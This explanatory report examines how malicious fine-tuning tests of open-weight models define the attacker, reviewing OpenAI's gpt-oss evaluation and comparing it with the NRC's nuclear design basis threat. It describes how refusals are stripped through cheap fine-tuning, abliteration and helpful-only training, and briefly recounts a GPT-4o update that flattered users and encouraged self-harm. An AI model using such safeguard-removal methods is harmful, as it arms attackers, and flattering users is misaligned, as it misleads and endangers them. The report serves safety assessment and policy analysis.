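# Defining the attacker in malicious fine-tuning tests of open-weight AI models

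## What is a malicious fine-tuning test, and why must it name an attacker?

A malicious fine-tuning test is a safety test for AI models that a developer plans to publish for anyone to download. Before the release, the developer trains a copy of the model to be as harmful as possible and measures how dangerous it has become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method under that name as OpenAI prepared to publish its gpt-oss model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treated this kind of analysis as necessary for any worst-case assessment of a downloadable model.

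The test result is a record of what one team achieved with a certain amount of money, skill and time. People outside the lab may have more of these, or far less, so the same result can be reassuring about some of them but provide very little evidence about others.

### Weights, training and refusals

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produces text by doing arithmetic with billions of stored numbers called weights. If the developer puts the weights online, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface.

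Training sets a model's weights: software feeds the model a large amount of text, checks its predictions of what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve them. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task instead of copying examples, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

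Refusals come from this later training, in which a developer trains the model to decline requests for, say, bomb-making instructions. This changes how the model responds to such requests much more than it changes what the model knows. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

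What a model can do also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools (such as a web browser or command line), memory and repeated attempts. A better scaffold can make a model more capable without changing its weights. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show the most it can do, whether through training, tools, prompting or repeated attempts.

### Why nobody can take a release back

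A company that runs a closed model can withdraw a version that turns out to be harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which had more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but has no reliable way to change or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

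The developer also cannot supervise those copies. It can ship the weights with a filter, a separate program that screens requests and replies, but the user can leave it off. The developer cannot see what people ask, so it cannot identify and ban abusive users. It can release a patched version, but anyone who prefers the unpatched one can keep using it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes releasing a model's weights as a step that a developer can take at any time but never undo. Z.AI therefore released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its servers, and it released the weights last, after the safety evaluations. A test can change the decision to release the weights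 only if it is run before that last stage.

### Why the released version is the wrong thing to test

Developers of open-weight models have tended to report how often the model refuses unsafe requests. One key flaw, according to Wallace and colleagues, is that this tests the released model, while a determined attacker will use an altered version. For example, the released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer them. Such a score measures only the refusals, which an attacker would remove first.

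A model's refusals are also easy to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights to nine kinds of tampering, searching through 40 configurations of each attack. It scored how fully and convincingly each model complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Five of the models had defences that other researchers had built specifically to resist tampering. The models are small by current standards, but trusting a larger model's refusals more would require a good argument.

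Tse and colleagues recommend that developers assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights through fine-tuning, and that they set lower danger thresholds for open-weight releases than for closed ones.

### Removing refusals and adding capability

An attacker can want two different things from fine-tuning, and they differ enormously in price.

One is to remove the refusals, leaving a model that does anything it is already capable of for anyone who asks. This has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. The original developer has already done most of the work. According to *Token Buncher* (2025), turning a raw model into a comparably harmful assistant from scratch takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours (hours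 of work by one AI processor). That is roughly 270 to 1,400 times the computing needed for harmful fine-tuning of a finished model, which therefore takes about two GPU-hours.

A recent technique called abliteration has made this even easier. It edits the weights directly to remove the model's ability to refuse, and free software now automates it. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, the process can take a few minutes, and the chief executive of one AI security company said a laptop costing about $400 is enough.

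The attacker's other possible aim is to add capability, making the model better at something dangerous than it was when its developer released it. This requires training data in the dangerous field, people who can tell good answers from bad ones, and usually a lot of computing power. The training can look harmless because, as Wallace and colleagues note, many of the relevant skills are dual-use. Someone who trains a model for ordinary laboratory science or network security may produce the dangerous version as a by-product.

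Both kinds of attacker need the model to stay competent. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, counts an attack as failed if the resulting model complies with any harmful request but has lost its coherence or usefulness. A test that measured only compliance would wrongly count that attack as a success.

### One model, two attackers

Suppose a lab has finished a model with a fair amount of knowledge about breaking into computer networks. With its refusals removed, it could teach the subject fairly well, but it fails at any task with more than a few steps. Can this model be made dangerous?

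Suppose the first attacker is a hobbyist with a few hundred dollars and a free weekend. The hobbyist can remove the model's refusals and will then have a decent tutor. Making the model carry out a long intrusion from start to finish would take training data the hobbyist doesn't have and computing the hobbyist can't pay for. If the lab is worried about the complete intrusion, this attacker probably can't get the model to do it.

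A team with several million dollars, experienced machine-learning engineers, a few professional hackers and six months would remove the refusals in the first afternoon. It could then raise the model's capabilities above their level at release by building practice networks, running reinforcement learning on them, and writing a scaffold that keeps the model on track through a long job. For this team, the answer may well be yes, and a test that allowed only a hobbyist's weekend of work would not have shown it. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker closer to this team, with a seven-figure computing budget.

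The weights are identical in both cases, so "can this model be made dangerous?" has no answer until someone says by whom.

The two attackers are not entirely separate, because the hobbyist can download an altered model that the team has published. Tse and colleagues regard this route as more important than any single class of attacker. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. But the largest open-weight models need serious hardware and expertise just to run, so a hobbyist with a $400 laptop can use only small ones. To be useful to a tester, a description of the hobbyist must therefore specify whether they can use models that others have altered and what size of model they can run.

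### Resources, skill and persistence

An attacker specification is a written statement of who the test assumes is attacking. It has three main parts.

Resources are the money, computing power, data, equipment, and help from other people that the attacker can use, including anything useful that others have already published. Skill covers knowledge of how to alter and run AI models and knowledge of the dangerous subject itself, and people often have one without the other. Persistence is how long the attacker keeps trying, and therefore how many attempts they can make.

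Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers in more detail, using six attributes, but these fit under the same three headings. One of Zhang's examples shows why a single scale from weak to strong is inadequate. The attacker is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, access to a shared university laboratory and months to spend, but less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. A tester who knew only that this person was "moderately capable" would have almost no idea what to test.

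Persistence is the easiest of the three to overlook, but it can matter a lot. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers against models' safeguards at around half when they had 10 attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so *p* is just under 7%. With 50 attempts, the same attacker's chance of success is about 97%. Real attempts aren't independent, and these were attacks on safeguards in general rather than on fine-tuned models, so the numbers are only an illustration. But a tester who stopped after one attempt would have reported a fairly robust system. Evaluators must also choose the number of attempts when they report pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and Zhang asks which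 *k* is right for a given attacker's time and money.

Labs' published policies vary a lot in how fully they define the attacker. Among the twelve that Zhang surveyed, one from the AI company Magic specifies skill, time and budget. It refers to an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, spending three months and $1 million on computing. Others mention only a "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actor, and several describe no attacker.

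### Bounds, and two ways of counting risk

A test result can support a claim about a lower bound or an upper bound on the capability attackers can reach. A lower bound is a level that someone has already shown to be reachable, and that others may exceed. An upper bound is a level that no attacker in the stated class will exceed. If a lab's team fine-tunes a model until it solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, that result is enough to establish 40 as a lower bound. To call 40 an upper bound, the lab must also claim that no attacker with the means it has assumed would reach 41.

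Tse and colleagues say that tampering tests give "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing. That seems right as a comparison, but a lab must still defend the claim that its result is an upper bound at all, since it may have tried its best and missed a more effective attack. If the lab doesn't state which class of attacker the bound covers, nobody can refute it, because nobody knows what would count as a counterexample. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, made the general point in testimony to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, which Zhang quotes. He said that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

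The other distinction, between absolute and marginal risk, concerns how the developer uses the test result. Absolute risk is the danger a model poses regardless of what else is available, while marginal risk is the danger its release adds to what is already available. A model that gives real help with a weapon has a high absolute risk, but if a free model released last month gives the same help, the new model's marginal risk may be close to zero. Developers of open-weight models often rely on marginal risk, which is reasonable to want to know. But small increases add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. If each of ten successive releases is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, the tenth can be much more dangerous than the first.

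Marginal risk, the risk a release adds, also depends on the attacker. For the hobbyist, the baseline is the ready-made models that already run on a cheap laptop, while for the funded team it is what they could build from any other open model. If two labs report a "small marginal increase" but have different attackers in mind, their results can't be compared because they measured from different baselines.

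Nuclear security offers a precedent for defining the attacker in writing. A design basis threat describes the attack a nuclear site must be able to withstand, including the number of attackers, their weapons and tactics, and any help from insiders. US regulators have spent decades drafting, revising and defending one without knowing who might attack or when. Their record is useful for malicious fine-tuning tests, which must define an attacker under the same kind of uncertainty. The comparison is limited because a developer cannot recall released weights when the description changes, whereas a nuclear plant can hire more guards.

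## What attacker did OpenAI assume for gpt-oss, and what did its tests find?

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe their attacker in a single paragraph. The attacker has technical expertise, knows machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and can collect specialist data on dangerous subjects. The attacker also has a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars, but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, and so has to start from OpenAI's published weights.

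That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, released with the models on 5 August 2025, training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. This figure excludes staff, data and earlier failed experiments, which probably account for most of the difficulty.

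The description covers the attacker's resources and skill fairly well but leaves out persistence. It doesn't specify a deadline, a number of attempts, or how many people are working on the attack.

The OpenAI team was in some respects better equipped than the attacker it described. To estimate what the most sophisticated actors could do, it used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, along with data that outsiders don't have. The paper assumes the attacker has a seven-figure budget but doesn't give the cost of OpenAI's own runs, so it is unclear whether the team spent as much.

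The person who fine-tunes the model also doesn't have to be the person who uses it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The test therefore covers a case in which experts produce a model that a novice could use. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice probably has, and argue that this helps them estimate an upper bound on the risk from novices. The extra expertise does make the estimate somewhat cautious for a novice who fine-tunes the model alone, but not for one who downloads a model that experts have already altered.

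### How the team trained the model

The team used only the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained versions of it for biology and for cybersecurity. The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The team didn't train a version for this because it judged that gpt-oss was not close to High in that category and that some extra fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

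OpenAI tried to limit what gpt-oss knew as well as what it would answer. It filtered harmful material, especially on dangerous biology, out of the text used for initial training, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

OpenAI made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss, meaning one trained not to refuse any request, by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. With mild adjustments to the training settings, the model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

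For biology, the team then added a web browser and specialist data. OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests, so the team trained the model to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. The data included:

- public sets of biology questions
- internal datasets, one of which covered tacit knowledge (what practitioners know but rarely write down) and came from work with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific
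- the browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its research product
- a synthetic dataset on debugging laboratory protocols, which the team made with the help of OpenAI's closed model o3

The team added the last of these because early experiments had shown that debugging was where the model fell furthest short of human experts.

OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. These are puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver breaks into or takes apart software to find a hidden string of text called the flag. The training challenges were high-school, collegiate or uncategorised, in fields such as cryptography and web applications. The team held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. It gave the model a browser and a command line with standard security tools. Solutions to public challenges are easy to find online,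 so the team blocked the websites that contained them, and it saw no cases of the model using the browser to cheat.

gpt-oss had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning before any of this. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected improvements in the areas they targeted, and no dramatic change in the model's general ability.

### What the tests found

| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after fine-tuning | Compared with o3 |
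|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts | Lower |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below the experts | One point higher in the paper, lower in the model card |
| ProtocolQA | 54% (80th percentile) | Below the experts | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts | Lower |
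| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Not measured | Within the margin of error of the original model | Three points lower in the model card |
| Five cyber ranges, without hints | Not measured | 0% | Also 0% |

#### Biology

Fine-tuning substantially raised the model's scores on many of the biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer and partly because it performed better at biology. On the long-form questions, which cover the stages of creating a biological threat from first idea to release, ending the refusals raised the score from about zero to above the expert score of about 20%.

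The fine-tuned model did worse at finding out why an experiment had failed. Each question in ProtocolQA, a dataset from the research organisation FutureHouse, contains a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added and the result of following it, and the model has to supply the fix. OpenAI turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which are harder. The 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 54%. Because a model may have seen the published protocols in training, and partly in response to outside reviewers, OpenAI added a second test, TroubleshootingBench. Experts wrote down 52 protocols that they had used in their own laboratories and that were unavailable online, then introduced errors into them. The 80th-percentile score among 12 PhD scientists was 36.4%. The fine-tuned model scored below the expert threshold on both tests.

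These shortfalls matter because OpenAI hypothesizes, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles to known biological threats. A model can write very well about a pathogen and still be unable to tell a beginner why the culture died. However, these are written tests, mostly on harmless biology, and no novice worked in a laboratory with the fine-tuned gpt-oss as part of the study.

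The comparison with o3 was fairly demanding. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, so refusals did not lower its score. They treated it as a stand-in for the most an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it into answering or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on everything else.

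SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, also ran four automated tests with OpenAI. The tests cover dangerous human pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that few biologists have. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. DeepSeek's model had not been maliciously fine-tuned, so the gap may be smaller if attackers fine-tune both.

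The team tried one low-effort way to improve the finished model's performance. It had several copies answer each multiple-choice question and used the most common answer, but scores did not improve.

OpenAI also checked whether halving the biology data had made gpt-oss worse at biology. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been halved. After the team removed o4-mini's refusals too, the two models performed similarly on biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore get no quick gain from training gpt-oss on more biology text. This seems a bit hopeful, because the comparison was between two ordinary amounts of biology data and does not isolate the effect of the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out. Wallace and colleagues also say that putting those documents back might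 have raised the scores.

#### Cybersecurity

Fine-tuning for cybersecurity achieved very little. The score on professional capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The scoring was generous because OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each challenge and reported pass@12, which requires only one success in 12 attempts.

The cyber ranges were harder. A cyber range is an imitation computer network in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole intrusion, with each step depending on earlier ones. OpenAI had five, and rated four easy and one medium. The medium one imitates an online shop, where the model must exploit several weaknesses and move between machines. No model, including o3, solved any of the five without hints. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, but expected that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the capture-the-flag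 challenges.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain in cybersecurity. Removing refusals and adding a browser had produced most of the improvement in biology, but neither helped much here. The original gpt-oss already never refused on the cybersecurity tests. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful for the task only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with security knowledge. It ran slow commands until time ran out, made mistakes with its tools, and dropped promising approaches too early.

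The team also trained the model to imitate successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3, and had it generate several possible next steps and pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Many more attempts would have helped, but the team estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge.

This result may mean that gpt-oss was already close to the best that a model of its size could do at the time, in which case a richer attacker would also have gained little. Or the 264 puzzles may have been the wrong training material. The model mostly failed to keep a long task on track, and short puzzles are not an obvious way to teach that. An attacker who built practice networks and a better scaffold might have made more progress. OpenAI acknowledges that both its data and its scaffolds were limited, so the result is much stronger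 evidence against this particular method than against the other methods available to an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

### Where the paper and the model card differ

OpenAI reported these tests in a paper and a model card, and the two accounts do not match exactly. The paper's results come from a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved shortly before training ended, while the model card's come from the released version. Wallace and colleagues describe the two versions as similar in capability but warn that the numbers are not exactly comparable.

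In the paper, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, while OpenAI reports in the card that o3 scored highest. The difference is too small to matter, because the test has 60 questions and each is worth about 1.7 points.

The paper and the model card also disagree about whether hints helped the models on the cyber ranges. OpenAI tested the models both without hints and with them, giving a rough plan for reaching the goal as the hint. The paper reports that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that hints led to some successes. The model card reports that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints".

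The hints matter because the assumed attacker has technical expertise. A skilled hacker could examine the network, work out a rough plan, and let the model do the tedious parts. The score with hints is therefore probably more relevant for this attacker, but the two accounts conflict on it. The card's result should count for more because it covers the weights that people can download. But if a nearly identical checkpoint did succeed with hints, the released model can't be far from doing so.

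The accounts also differ in tone about SecureBio's work. Wallace and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model as similar to o3 on SecureBio's four automated tests. In the card, OpenAI summarises a broader assessment, which also included longer design tasks and manual testing by experts, and reports that the model remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth. Both can be true, because a model that matches another on multiple-choice questions may still be worse at long tasks, which are closer to what an attacker needs.

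### How OpenAI used the results

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests before the release. In assessing absolute risk, it concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with what OpenAI calls its "field-leading training stack".

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, meaning whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities available from open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

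Much of the argument about absolute risk relies on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, so it was presumably below High as well. This is a sensible way to use tests that have no natural pass mark, but any mistake in the judgement about o3 carries over to gpt-oss. The margin for error was small in biology, where OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025, the month before the gpt-oss release. The margin was wider in cybersecurity, where even the best models OpenAI had released were well below High.

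OpenAI also had direct evidence from the comparisons with human experts on protocol debugging. It also pointed out that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on visual observation.

The card is inconsistent about whether the tests provide upper or lower bounds. OpenAI says it designed the biology tests to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities". It says the cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds, because a better scaffold or elicitation could raise them substantially. The Safety Advisory Group's conclusion requires an upper bound in both domains.

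Wallace and colleagues did not set out to decide in the paper whether the release was safe. They describe that as a broader judgement, which also depends on the available safeguards and how an attack might unfold. In the original abstract, they wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". This is a claim about marginal risk, so it would hold even if every open model of the time were dangerous.

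### What later models have scored

These results reflect the models of summer 2025, and some were out of date before OpenAI published them. SecureBio had used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the strongest open-weight model available, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing. OpenAI ran its own biology tests on both and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, even though nobody had fine-tuned them for harm.

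OpenAI's closed models have since moved well past o3. The company still uses several of the same biology tests, so it is possible to follow the change:

| Test | Expert threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% |

Newer models refuse many of these questions, which lowers their scores. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, GPT-6 Astra's scores rise to 45.4% on ProtocolQA and 63.5% on TroubleshootingBench. Its tacit knowledge score rises from 63.3% to 90%, above the expert threshold of 80%. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology and is considering retiring both the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because their scores may no longer distinguish between models.

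In 2025, OpenAI said protocol debugging was what the fine-tuned gpt-oss model could not yet do well enough. But GPT-6 Astra also scores below the 54% threshold on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI treats it as High anyway, so missing that threshold is weak evidence that a model is below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss model's shortfall on TroubleshootingBench is more informative, since the newer models have passed that benchmark's threshold.

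SecureBio's tests show a similar rise. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's best score on the virology troubleshooting test was 53.5%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the questions. But progress in biology has not been steady from one release to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up.

The change in cybersecurity is far larger. By July 2026, models had solved most of OpenAI's original capture-the-flag challenges so reliably that the company replaced them with 63 harder ones, which GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it already rated High in cybersecurity, had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.7% on the new set. By September, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test as too easy and rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the level above High. With the right tools and access, that model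 can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. During one test, it found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the two models OpenAI released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have the same Critical rating.

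OpenAI's newer system cards do not include the five cyber ranges on which every model scored zero. The nearest equivalent is an outside test by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

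These later scores show how quickly a test can go from impossible to too easy, but they all belong to closed models, so they aren't evidence of what an attacker could download today. Wallace and colleagues expected open models to follow, and warned that even small ones might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

The paper assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget and the tools of 2025. OpenAI used o3 to make some of the biology training data, and a predecessor of o3 to produce the example solutions for hacking challenges. An attacker starting now could use any stronger model that would do the work, either to write training data or to build the scaffold that OpenAI's team lacked in 2025. A test of the same gpt-oss weights with the same budget could therefore give a different result today.

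## How do nuclear regulators decide which attackers a plant must withstand?

OpenAI described the attacker for its gpt-oss tests in one paragraph written for that release. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has since the late 1970s kept a written description of the attacker that plants must withstand, and it employs specialists to review that description.

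The NRC calls this description the design basis threat, and calls each element of it, such as the number of attackers or the size of a vehicle bomb, an adversary characteristic. A company that wants to run a plant must give the NRC a security plan explaining how it would defend the site against the attack described. NRC inspectors later check the plant against the same description, partly by staging mock attacks.

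### Why the NRC invented an attacker

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not at first define a minimum threat that plants had to prepare for. In *Nuclear Powerplant Security* (1977), Congress's auditing agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that protection varied from plant to plant and that some guard forces had major shortcomings. It blamed the differences largely on the lack of a defined minimum threat.

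Defining an attacker was hard because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew of no credible threat to any plant. In *Why a Design Basis Threat?*, an account from inside the agency, Burnett explains that the NRC had already decided that plants needed protection against sabotage and wanted that protection to be consistent. It therefore invented an attacker with characteristics that would lead anyone designing against them to the level of protection it wanted.

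The design basis threat was therefore meant as a tool for designing defences, not as a forecast. The NRC did look at real attackers too. Mullen's *Generic Adversary Characteristics and the Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities* recounts that the Commission ordered a systematic study of the people who might attack nuclear sites. The NRC's summary, *Generic adversary characteristics*, came out in March 1979. It concluded that terrorists and organised criminals commit the resources they think the crime requires. A harder target may therefore attract a larger effort, which makes it hard to fix an attacker's budget in advance.

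### From intelligence reports to a vote

GAO described the NRC's procedure in detail in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), and the account below reflects practice at that time.

The NRC's threat assessment staff read reports and secure databases that intelligence and law enforcement agencies provide, as the NRC gathers no intelligence itself. They look for any mention of nuclear plants and for capabilities that terrorists have acquired anywhere in the world and might use against a plant. Twice a year they report to the commissioners on the threat and recommend any changes to the design basis threat. They report urgent changes immediately.

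In 1999, the staff began developing a screening process to make these recommendations more consistent. An initial screen removes characteristics that are already in the design basis threat, and those that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For whatever remains, the staff consider:

- which groups have shown the capability, and whether they operate internationally or in the US, or only in other countries
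- where they showed it, and whether that place was stable or in the middle of an insurgency or civil war
- how often they have used it, and how easy it is to get on the open or black market
- what they used it against, how and why, and whether the target was as well protected as a nuclear plant

Suppose NRC staff read that insurgents in a civil war abroad often fire a certain rocket at army checkpoints. The frequency of the attacks counts in favour of including the rocket among the weapons a plant must withstand, but their location and target count against it. The NRC reasons that terrorists preparing an attack inside the US would find it harder to keep their plans secret and get supplies than insurgents in their own country. If dealers started selling the same rocket on the American black market, the case for including it would become much stronger.

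The staff may then ask intelligence agencies for more information before deciding what to recommend. Their office reviews and endorses the recommendation, and plant owners, state governments and other federal agencies may comment on a draft. The NRC's five commissioners make the final decision by majority vote and can overrule the staff.

### How many attackers?

Deciding how many attackers a plant must withstand, for example, takes a lot of judgement. Most terrorist attacks have happened outside the US, and GAO found that intelligence specific to nuclear plants was very limited. For the design basis threat that the NRC adopted in 2003, the staff had to work from attacks on other kinds of targets.

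The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that later codified similar requirements, outlines the method. Analysts examined group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years and compared the results with earlier analyses to find long-term trends. They kept the few very large attacks in the data. They also studied the small number of attacks on protected sites and terrorists' training manuals.

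The size of the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 depends on how the attacks are counted. Nineteen hijackers used four aircraft, which makes a group of 19 if this was one attack, or an average of just under five if it was four. One US government report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four coordinated teams. The NRC staff concluded that several cells like these would not necessarily all attack the same plant.

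The staff also considered a larger number of attackers but rejected it because a bigger cell would be more likely to be detected before it could strike. This argument is reasonable, although the authorities failed to stop the 19 hijackers in 2001. The commissioners accepted the staff's final number, which is secret but falls within the size range of most known terrorist cells.

The NRC knows that a group larger than most known terrorist cells could exceed the number of attackers it requires a plant to withstand.

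For some other characteristics, the staff relied on practical reasoning as well as intelligence. When they set the weight of equipment and explosives each attacker could carry, they considered that a heavy load would slow the attackers down and that a small amount of explosive could do a lot of damage. They chose a boat bomb large enough to significantly damage a plant's water intake, partly because a bigger one would do little more damage.

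### What a private guard force must be ready for

The NRC described the 2003 version of its design basis threat as "the largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law (quoted in Holt and Andrews, 2007, *Nuclear Power Plants*). The NRC states that the design basis threat is not a worst case. People can imagine endless attacks, so no plant could prepare for all of them.

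Plant guards generally have access only to weapons that civilians can own. Shooting down an airliner would take military weapons, so the NRC leaves attacks from the air out of the design basis threat and relies on the armed forces and aviation security to prevent them. Plants must still have ways to limit the damage if an aircraft hits. The NRC also expects guards to resist a force larger than the one in the design basis threat, though less effectively.

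The design basis threat therefore combines judgements about what attackers might do and what guards can reasonably handle. The NRC has declined to set detailed criteria for what is reasonable, saying they would restrict its judgement.

Nuclear regulators can argue for leaving out a strong attacker because the government is supposed to step in when an attack is too much for a plant's guards. A developer of open-weight models can't make the same argument, because once someone has downloaded a model, neither the developer nor the government can reliably stop them from fine-tuning it. The authorities may still catch them later, when they try to build a weapon.

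#### Enemies of the United States

One exclusion dates from 1967, before the design basis threat existed. That year the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, ruled that plants need not protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. During a dispute over a construction permit, someone had asked whether a reactor should be able to survive a missile attack from Cuba. The commission answered that defending against such weapons was the military's job.

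The phrase "enemy of the United States" is vague and could easily cover a terrorist group. When the NRC proposed adding vehicle bombs in 1993, the industry argued that only such an enemy would use one. The NRC rejected this argument in *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994) because the vehicle, the explosives and the know-how were all available inside the country. In 2007, it added that the design basis threat defines attackers by what they can do, whatever their nationality or sponsor. An attack can therefore exceed the design basis threat even if it doesn't come from an enemy of the United States.

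OpenAI also left out anyone able to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because such an actor has little need for gpt-oss. The NRC, by contrast, leaves out foreign militaries because somebody else is responsible for stopping them.

#### Different sites, different attackers

The NRC also sets the attacker according to the harm an attack could cause, which it calls a graded approach. Sites with material that could go into a nuclear weapon must withstand a stronger attack than power plants must. Most research reactors hold little nuclear material, and the NRC does not require them to defend against the design basis threat.

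The Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons sites, takes the same approach. Its officials told GAO that the theft or detonation of a nuclear weapon would be "orders of magnitude" worse than sabotage at a power plant. The NRC also assumes that thieves would need greater capabilities than saboteurs, because a thief has to get out again with the material, while a saboteur who is willing to die only has to get in.

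#### What the public can read

The public version of the design basis threat is deliberately general. Before 2007, it described several well-trained and dedicated people with hand-carried weapons and help from a knowledgeable insider. The NRC keeps the exact numbers, weapons and bomb sizes in restricted documents, which it shows only to people with clearance and a need to know.

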